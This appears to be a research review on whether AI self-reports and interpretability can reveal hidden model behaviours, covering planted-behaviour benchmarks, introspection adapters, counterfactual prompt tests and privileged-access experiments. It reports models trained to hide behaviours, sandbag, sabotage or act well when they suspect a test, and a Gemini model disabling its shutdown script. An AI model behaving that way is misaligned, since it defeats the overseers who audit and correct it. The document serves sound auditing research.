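More clean trials wouldn't make the absence of a report more informative. The model misses 80 of the 100 conversations that contain the state, so when it reports nothing, the chance that the state is present falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. An auditor trying to confirm that a model has no hidden goal would learn almost nothing from the model not reporting one.

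### From "bread" to a goal

The calculation assumed that models that are good at reporting injected words are also good at reporting the states people worry about. In a post about their paper *Latent Introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues write that if models can detect injected concepts, "it stands to reason" that they can access naturally occurring activations too. This is a natural inference, since a model's later layers receive both kinds of activation in the same form. But Lindsey warns that the mechanisms behind the results could be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized", and there are several reasons to expect that the skill won't carry over easily.

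A model may find it easier to report an injected concept than a goal it learned in training. An injected concept such as "bread" appears suddenly, is unrelated to the conversation, and is often far stronger than anything the model would produce by itself. A trained goal fits with everything around it and may not correspond to a single vector. For example, a model that tries to please whoever grades it might have one pattern for recognising a grader and others for guessing what the grader likes, but none for the whole goal. The goal may also be active only when there is a grader to please, so the model would have nothing to report if asked about its goals at another time. Developers don't train models to deny thinking about bread, but they do train them to sound harmless, which could make them less likely to report such a goal.

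Models may still be able to report their goals, but a test of this has to use states that arise without being injected. Researchers already know roughly what such a test would look like. For example, Anthropic's researchers have tried to detect from Claude's activations whether it suspects it is being tested. To check Claude's reports of that suspicion, they would need a measure of it that doesn't depend on what Claude tells them, and they would have to show that changing what it measures also changes how Claude behaves. Otherwise they might be checking the self-report against a pattern that has no effect on Claude's behavior.

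Next, the researchers would need pairs of conversations that look equally like tests to an outside reader, but where the measure detects suspicion in only one. If Claude's answers tracked the difference, Claude couldn't be working them out from the transcript. Asking Claude to choose between several states, including "none of these", would guard against a push towards "yes". To test for bypassing, the researchers would suppress the suspicion without changing the conversation and see whether the report disappeared. They would also need thousands of conversations without suspicion, to find out how often Claude reports it anyway.

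Most of this is ordinary experimental work, but measuring suspicion is an obstacle. Researchers know which word they injected, but to identify a natural state they have to rely on an interpretability tool that makes mistakes. When Claude's report conflicts with the tool's reading, they won't automatically know which is wrong.

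## Can self-reports be checked without opening the model?

Researchers can check a self-report without examining activations. They can plant a behaviour in the model and compare the report with it, or run a counterfactual test by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. If both checks work well, research on self-report needs interpretability much less, because researchers don't have to get the right answer from an error-prone interpretability tool.

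### Models with planted secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B with planted behaviours that the models rarely admit to. There are 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways. Some models flatter every user. Others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally. Others invent citations about AI safety, favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or present fake solutions to unsolvable programming problems.

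Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through invented documents that described it. They report that the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The 9% is more interesting, because those models had seen only examples, while the models trained on documents may just have been repeating what they had read. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The tougher of the two kinds of training they used brought both rates down to 2% or less, so asking these models directly is nearly useless.

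The benchmark measures how well other methods do. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box tools, which use its internals.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
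| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and writing the start of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering vectors meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three black-box tools in the table used many varied prompts written by another model. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with tougher training against confession, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

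An auditor can learn a lot without looking inside a model, as in the case of the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had it write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried the same introduction, and the model responded with praise. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

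The investigator was partly to blame. On a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have used the clue. The honesty vectors often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which is a different problem.

The ranking of tools also depends on how researchers planted the behaviour. Having the model continue raw text worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and then given the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the interpretability of models with planted behaviours depends strongly on the training method. A model that picks up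 a bad goal by accident probably won't have been trained on thousands of documents describing it, so the best scores in *AuditBench* may not carry over to the cases auditors worry about most.

### One adapter for many models

Planted behaviours can also provide training data. The add-on that Shenoy and colleagues call an introspection adapter works as follows.

1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a different known behaviour. One copy might act as a dishonest car mechanic who plays down safety problems.
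2. Attach the same small add-on to every copy, ask about unusual habits, and train only the add-on until each copy states its own behaviour.
3. Attach it to copies left out of that training and have another model grade the answers. Then use preference training to favour accurate answers over invented ones.
4. Attach the finished adapter to a new model made from the same base, and ask.

With the adapter, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for activation oracles, the best white-box tool. But in the revised *AuditBench* results, the best black-box tool succeeded 58.0% of the time, so the adapter's lead over clever prompting may be very small. Its lead over the white-box tools looks more reliable.

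The adapter also worked on models quite unlike those it was trained on. Nine of these models had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. Shenoy and colleagues had another model condense the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one was correct 57.8% of the time. The answers never mentioned the cipher, but they did reveal that the models would do whatever users asked.

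These success rates don't count the many false claims. In one cipher case counted as a success, the first of the five guesses was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which the adapter often makes up. The second guess was right, but an auditor without an answer key would have had no reason to prefer it.

Shenoy and colleagues say the problem is worst on the base model, where the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training. Adding harmless personas, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, to the adapter's training data cut its average rate of correct reports on *AuditBench* from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it had learned that many models have nothing bad to report.

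Ten earlier methods had failed to reliably identify the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models, which deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers described the model as sandbagging in some way, compared with 15.8% of answers from *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single such answer raises the chance that this one does from 1% to only about 2%. More answers from the same model might not help much, since it could repeat the same false claim. Shenoy and colleagues also had no harmless models of the same size for comparison, and they caution that the adapter may have detected something other than sandbagging.

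Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an alternative to the introspection adapter on seven planted behaviours. The alternative adapter detected all seven, while the introspection adapter missed some and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. The alternative also reported wrong behaviours about half as often. However, it uses the suspect model's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

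The most important failure involved a Llama version of the model with a planted motive to exploit its graders' biases. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the goal behind them. A reader of that list might well guess what the habits had in common, but hidden goals are the kind of thing people want self-report or interpretability to reveal.

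The adapter is also weaker on behaviours that were there from the start. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, 22–26% of reports were correct if the behaviours were added after the adapter's training, but only 8–10% if they were in the base model throughout. That is still better than the 0% without an adapter, but a developer worried about a frontier model mostly needs to know about behaviours it already has.

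Planting hundreds of behaviours takes a lot of work, though the finished adapter takes little effort to apply. *WaXup* (2026) tries to get more training data from the same behaviours by merging models that have different ones and training on combined descriptions.

### Self-report, or a probe that answers in words?

The blogger bigsnarfdude (2026) suspects in *LLM Brain Probes vs LLM Behavioural Language* that the adapter is just a probe with more verbose output. Both get their information from the model's activations, but the adapter has to express it through the model's language, which developers train most directly and which a model could most easily use to hide something. On this argument, auditors should trust the probe more.

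Some of Shenoy and colleagues' results support the comparison. Adding a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a very small adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. The adapter therefore probably learned little about the behaviours themselves. Shenoy and colleagues also applied the logit lens to a model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output, much like the lost detections that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found. With the adapter, they persisted to the output. This was one behaviour in one model, but it suggests that the adapter mainly helps the model report information it already had.

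But unlike a probe, the adapter leaves the model to describe the behaviour in words, and sometimes the model describes one that appeared nowhere in the adapter's training. As for the worry about language, Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the *AuditBench* models not to confess, and the adapter still got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56. A model with its own reasons to hide something might resist the adapter better.

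It seems fair to call the result a self-report, since a model is describing its own tendencies, but Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that it is introspection. A good score can't establish introspection because it doesn't rule out causal bypassing, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also points out.

The cost of this method matters more to a funder than what it is called. The money goes into planting behaviours and training on them. Attaching an adapter requires access to the model's parameters, so a customer with only a chat window can't do it, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals.

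### Editing the prompt

Planted behaviours are artificial, but counterfactual tests can check explanations of a model's ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such tests with a four-step pipeline called CHIVE.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers a large number of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
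2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, reruns the model and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It does this 5 to 15 times with different edits.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain animation code with a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite its parameter names, the function picks a whole number from 0 up to one less than "max", then adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers.

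When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared 57% of the time. Gemma did just as badly when it saw the function without the surrounding code. Even a comment explaining what the two parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73%. The names had evidently misled Gemma, and if it had given that as its reason, anyone could have confirmed that explanation without knowing anything about its activations.

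An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, not counting the cost of running the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as an answer key, because the investigator's written explanation may leave out a cause or get one wrong.

### Do interpretability tools help predict the results?

Karvonen and colleagues then used that key to test interpretability tools. They gave an agent a transcript and a claim, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often Gemma made the mistake, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed the rate by at most 15.

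Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. They could read activations but not change them, since changing them would be close to running the experiment. The table shows how often an agent gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
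|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini perform much worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when the agents could use the tools more often. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

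The agents did pay attention to the tools. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals and chose a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting for a different tool. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent that read them concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, while the agent that read only the transcript got this right.

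Karvonen and colleagues' main explanation is that the tools describe what is in the activations but seldom what causes what. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated the connection in only 3 of 479 cases. The agents had to guess the connection, and the tools tended to bias them towards thinking that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

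This also helps explain why the same kinds of tools had looked good on planted behaviours. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an oracle can find a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, which is a strong clue. But the causes of ordinary mistakes are in the prompt, where the agent can already see them.

Karvonen and colleagues weakened even the case for using these tools to suggest explanations. They took four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested a cause, including the English prompts that received Russian replies. They described only the behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in nine tries out of ten. The autoencoder's suggestion was still useful because it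 showed the researchers where to look, but a short prompt might have given them the same suggestion.

### How much to make of the failure

Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody needs to predict the result of an experiment they can run. The comparison is useful as a stand-in for cases where no clean experiment exists, and those cases may differ. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that something like writing code to fool a grader may have a clearer representation, which the tools could read more easily.

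The comparison also left out much of interpretability, including circuit analysis and any method that examines the model's parameters. The activations might contain the information in a form that today's tools don't extract, or they might not contain it at all. Since some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

Developers often use these tools to find out what a model believed, and only indirectly to find out what caused its behaviour. Anthropic has reported, for example, that a model saw a way round its permissions as legitimate. No prompt edit can confirm that directly. But, as Karvonen and colleagues note, the finding is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it seen the workaround as forbidden, which is a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive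 evidence" for now.

The researchers had little reason to want this result, since three of the four work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its own audits, and Karvonen helped invent one of them.

### Training models on the experiments

Researchers can also use the same experiments to train a model to explain itself. Karvonen and colleagues showed models one of their own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, using the measured result as the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on investigations by Claude, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B on investigations it carried out on itself.

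They then tested the models on a task that was not in the training data. A user gave an opinion about a personal dispute, or a prompt suggested the answer to an exam question, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The table shows how often the models said yes before and after training.

| Model and hint | When the hint had mattered | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
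| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost everything; afterward it could tell the cases apart, at least for opinions. The large model made almost no false claims but still missed most of the hints that had changed its answer. Its underlying probabilities were better than its yes-or-no answers, so its threshold for answering yes may explain some of the misses. The results are still progress, because earlier training of this kind had carried over only to similar tasks, such as from one style of hint to another.

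On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models also improved a lot. But they only matched Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript, and a different model trained on the same data did as well as the model predicting itself.

Users really want open explanations, because these could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. The results for open explanations were much weaker. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to answer "why did you do that?", the large model's accuracy at naming the hint as the cause only when it was the cause rose from 59% to 68%. The small model didn't improve. On the CHIVE investigations, the trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. Reading these explanations helped weak models predict the experiments' results, but strong models did worse than with the transcript alone.

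Researchers can train a model to answer questions that anyone could answer by rerunning it, but this training doesn't yet reliably produce useful explanations.

### Where behaviour runs out

A counterfactual test needs behaviour that occurs often enough to measure, so CHIVE investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of answers to a prompt. A model that sabotaged one answer in a thousand would show no sabotage in 30 answers about 97% of the time. More samples would help catch rare sabotage, but not a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Reruns would show no sabotage, and the model's false report that it never sabotages anything would go undetected.

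In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an automated agent audit five models. The auditors correctly identified the three that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag the two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is much less reassuring about careful saboteurs than about clumsy ones.

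Behavioural tests also can't distinguish between internal processes that produce the same answers. Most reruns with different numbers wouldn't expose Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it adds. Claims about beliefs are even harder to check. If a developer rewrites a test to look more realistic and the model starts to misbehave, it may have behaved well before because it suspected a test. But the new version may also have made the task seem more urgent or the target more deserving. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the prompt fixed and change the suspicion directly by intervening on the model's activations.

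The checking view is therefore wrong if it holds that self-report research always needs interpretability to supply the answers against which reports are checked. Researchers can get thousands of good answers at low cost from planted behaviours and edited prompts. Interpretability tools, which were supposed to do the checking, also did badly on the closest thing to a fair test. The remaining case for interpretability is narrower. It covers beliefs and well-hidden tendencies, and it favours methods that change a model's internals over those that only read them.

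This supports the replacement view less than it might seem to. When a behaviour is visible and the model is available, a developer can run the experiment and doesn't need to ask the model. Here, the need for reverse-engineering fell mostly because a capable outside model read transcripts and tried things out. Self-report would be most useful where no experiment is possible, but that is also where it's hardest to know whether training on the easy cases has carried over.

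The source of the training data changes for the merger view. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training interpretability tools on CHIVE's results, so that their outputs include causes as well as concepts. Behavioural experiments would then provide the training answers for both self-report and interpretability, and a dataset of them would be useful whichever approach worked better.

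## Does a model know things about itself that an outside observer cannot learn?

Researchers can use records of a model's behaviour to train other models as well as the model itself. If another model learned to predict the first one just as well, it could replace self-report, without the bias towards flattering answers that Blandfort and Pawar found. Funders therefore have a special reason to support self-report only if models have privileged access, an advantage over outside observers in describing themselves.

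### The standard test

Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2024.

1. Record how model A responds to many prompts.
2. Train A to predict properties of its own responses.
3. Train a different model, B, on the same examples of A's behaviour.
4. Ask both models about A's responses to new kinds of prompt, and compare.

self-advantage = A's accuracy at predicting A − B's accuracy at predicting A

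A could outperform B just by being the more capable model, so Binder and colleagues repeated the test with the roles swapped. Training A changed its behaviour slightly, and they trained B on the changed behaviour, which if anything helped B.

In one task, models had to predict the second character of their own continuation of the text "Early in 1931, the". Asking for the whole continuation would have been too easy, because a model could ignore the question and just continue the text. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

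After training on 30,000 examples, Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

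The models also became better at estimating how likely their answers were to have a given property, even though Binder and colleagues trained them only on their single most likely answers. For example, a model that says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal should give a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

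Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed on long responses, which a model can't write in full internally before producing its first word. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

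The self-advantage also disappeared on a question closer to safety, namely whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so both had learned something.

### Explaining internal computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applied the test to explanations whose training labels came mostly from interpretability procedures. For descriptions of features inside Llama-3.1-8B, the trained copy of Llama scored 0.45 and the similarly sized Qwen3-8B scored 0.41. The difference was larger when the models were trained on little data. With 0.8% of the features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on a related measure, while Qwen reached 35%. Llama's final score was also higher. This could matter in practice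 because good labels are expensive.

But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, described the features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.40 when it learned to read Llama-3.1-8B's activations from scratch. It matched Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.45 once the researchers had separately trained a layer to translate the activations. On whole activations rather than single features, it remained well behind even with the translation. A model seems to start with an advantage in reading its own activations, but a closely related model shares that advantage, and other models can sometimes match its performance.

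Each model was also better than the other at predicting what would happen when researchers replaced some of its own activations. Qwen's predictions of its own results were exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama's predictions of Qwen. Llama predicted its own results 49% of the time, compared with 42% for Qwen. Even without the inserted activation, each model beat an outsider that had received it, so much of the advantage didn't come from reading that activation. The prompts had short answers, such as the country whose capital is Paris, so each model may have been simulating its own answer.

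The task with hints gave a less clear result. In 63% of cases, Qwen was exactly right about how it would have answered without the hint, while Llama was right about Qwen in 15%. But Qwen also predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, 33% to 18%.

The researchers still see privileged access here, because each model predicted itself better than it predicted the other. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Llama hardly learned the task and its guesses at the new answer were no better than chance. If Qwen's behaviour is simply easier to predict, a competent predictor would do better on Qwen than on Llama, as Qwen did, and Llama would show little difference either way.

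### A null result with the same pair of models

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the prompt edits from their CHIVE pipeline. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about how edits would affect Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with claims about Llama. On more than a thousand new claims about each model, the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own.

The test was large enough to detect an advantage like the one Binder and colleagues found. When Karvonen and colleagues compared the trained Qwen with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same claims, the margin of error was about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test could have missed a very small self-advantage, but an advantage that small would be of little use to an auditor.

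Karvonen and colleagues write that they are "uncertain what explains the difference" from the earlier positive result with hints, which used the same two models. The earlier result clearly favoured self-prediction only for Qwen, so the results clearly conflict only for that model, which had a large advantage in the earlier experiment and none in the other.

They offer two possible explanations. One is that privileged access may be fragile, as the null result on hints from Binder and colleagues also suggests. The other is that a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can learn to use any private information, and this takes longer when the behaviours are diverse. If so, the advantage should appear with more data. In the feature experiment the advantage was largest with little data, but there the outsider had to learn to read another model's activations, whereas in CHIVE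 both models read ordinary text.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

Researchers have refuted some apparent privileged access without using a second language model. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama a series of sentences, each with a label computed from Llama's own activations, and asked it to label new ones. Llama did well above chance, which they took as a sign that it could monitor its internal states. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the same labels, giving them only the representations of the words before Llama's layers had processed them, and the classifiers matched or beat Llama.

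The sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and many of the labels followed from the meaning. Singh and colleagues therefore also made labels from an arbitrary direction in Llama's activations that was unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label. This is evidence against broad access to activations, although a model could still have access to states that matter to its behaviour.

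They found the same problem with an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured Rome or Paris. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as Llama-3-70B and clearly better than Gemma-3-27B. It probably used something simple, such as how common the names are.

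According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

### Explanations that follow the model

*Introspective Coupling* approaches the question without a second predictor. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change if they removed a hint or another cue, while limiting how far its ordinary behaviour could drift:

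training loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

Qwen's behaviour still drifted a little, but the researchers never updated the explanations used in training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. When the researchers removed the penalty on drift, Qwen described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

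More surprisingly, this worked when all the explanations came from Llama, even though they agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, but its accuracy about itself was 69%, compared with 88% when it had learned from its own explanations.

The researchers also swapped activations between prompts. Swaps that changed Qwen's answer tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The answer and the explanation therefore seem to share some computation. This is better evidence than a high score alone, because an outsider's predictions aren't connected to Qwen's activations in this way.

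This is not the standard test, though. The researchers say they ruled out that the new behaviour was just easier for any model to predict, but an outsider trained on records of that behaviour might still have matched Qwen. They describe their result as a different and potentially stronger form of privileged access.

### The largest advantage so far

The most recent positive result, from November 2026, bears most directly on safety. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same network as the assistant but is trained only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. In tests of whether it could detect sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on programming tests and similar misconduct, the observer scored 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. Two larger models trained on the same data, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super,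 scored 0.684 and 0.647.

That gap probably overstates the observer's advantage, because the outsiders failed at tasks that needed no private information. Some test replies claimed to come from a human, or to have run code that never ran. GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen's behaviour, detected these almost perfectly (0.995) by reading the transcripts. The trained outsiders scored only about 0.6, so the training or the answer format may have worked badly for them. On lies under pressure, where this problem was absent, one version of Inkling-Small beat the observer by 0.851 to 0.814.

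GLM-5.3, a more competent outsider, scored 0.828 overall. The observer's lead over it was real but much smaller, and it disappeared when both models reasoned before answering. Training GLM-5.3 on the data about Qwen might have narrowed the gap further, but nobody did this. The researchers also tested only one direction, so they can't rule out that Qwen3.6-27B is just good at this kind of task.

### What separates the positive results from the null ones

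The table collects the main comparisons. Where the outcome has two numbers, the target's score comes before the outsider's.

| Task | Target and outsider | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a property of a short answer | Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o | 30,000 examples of the target's behaviour | 48.5% and 31.8% |
| The same, roles swapped | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B | The same | 49.4% and 36.6% |
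| Predict whether a hint or challenge changes the answer | Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o | Examples of the target's behaviour | 74.5% and 76.5% |
| Describe internal features | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Feature labels | 0.45 and 0.41 |
| Predict the effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Measured effects | 64% and 54% |
| Predict the answer without a hint | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Reruns without the hint | 63% and 15% |
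| The same, roles swapped | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | The same | 18% and 33% |
| Predict the effect of varied prompt edits | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both ways | 23,944 claims about measured effects | No self-advantage |
| Predict labels computed from activations | Llama-3.1-8B, input-only classifier | Labelled examples | Classifier as good or better |
| Explain behaviour that has drifted | Qwen3-8B, no outsider | Explanations of the old behaviour | New behaviour favoured in 63–82% of conflicts |
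| Detect misconduct in transcripts | Qwen3.6-27B, Inkling-Small | About 50,000 questions and answers | 0.907 and 0.684 |

Response length explains much of this. Models predicted themselves best when the answer was a word, a number or a letter, which they could plausibly simulate internally. Binder and colleagues found that the ability disappeared for long responses, and most of the behaviours in CHIVE appear in long responses. The drift experiment fits this pattern, since its weakest result was for refusals, which the researchers judged from free-form text instead of a single token.

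The results for hints were mixed. Llama-3.1-70B had no advantage over its outside observer, Qwen3-8B had a large one, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse than its observer. The models, the question formats and the models' ability to learn the task all differed, so these results don't isolate a cause.

The target's advantage also depends on how much an outsider can learn from the text. A classifier did not need Llama's activations when the words revealed the label, and Opus could often predict the effect of a prompt edit from a transcript. An outsider has more difficulty when the question contains an activation, because it must first learn to read another model's internal format. This gives the target an advantage, but that advantage is limited to questions about activations.

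Limiting drift is a less promising explanation. *Introspective Coupling* found it essential, and Karvonen and colleagues did not limit drift in their main experiment. But when they trained a version of Qwen whose ordinary behaviour hardly changed, its predictions were no better.

Nobody has yet varied response length while keeping the models, the training and the kind of question the same. One test would be to repeat the CHIVE comparison on Qwen and Llama using only behaviours that show up in a one-word answer. If self-simulation is the main source of privileged access, a self-advantage should appear for one-word answers and shrink as responses get longer.

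### Useful without privileged access, unreliable with it

A null result means that the target predicts itself no better than an outsider does, but both may still predict well. In CHIVE, the trained Qwen3-8B predicted itself about as well as the far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 predicted it. Accurate self-reports can be useful even if they don't come from introspection. A company that can train its model to give them may still want to, because users can then ask the model about itself in the same conversation without running a second model.

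If a model has no privileged access to the facts in question, auditors lose the reason to prefer its reports to those of an outside model. They could train the outside model without changing the original, and would probably want to if they were investigating misconduct. But a null result on one task doesn't rule out privileged access to something else, such as whether the model suspects it is being tested. The comparisons so far mostly cover behaviour that researchers could measure, because they needed correct answers for training.

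A positive result shows only that a model predicts itself better than the observer it is compared with. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, Llama beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama's behavior, but was still wrong more than half the time. Its advantage was in predicting things like the second character of a word, which anyone could find out by running the model. Lindsey accepts that models have this kind of privileged access but doesn't think it shows explicit awareness of their own processing. Singh and colleagues similarly point out that a model uses its internal states to judge whether a review is positive, but nobody would say it is introspecting on them.

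Access also doesn't make a model honest. A model might predict its own sabotage better than anyone else could, yet still deny it. The denial would be harder to check because an outsider trained on the same records would predict the sabotage less accurately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* doesn't test models with hidden goals. The researchers worry that misalignment in the assistant could spread to the observer, since the two share a network. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade the observer.

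## How to divide a research budget under each answer

### What the laboratories are paying for

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved their interpretability teams away from reverse-engineering models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind explained that it no longer aims for a complete account of how a model works. Instead, it picks a safety problem that current models show, finds a measurable task that stands in for the problem, and starts with the methods that need the fewest resources.

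The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from one prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent enormous effort, did no better than this crude vector.

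Another of DeepMind's examples did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled the script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority. Gemini then always complied. DeepMind used to think that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous, but no longer does.

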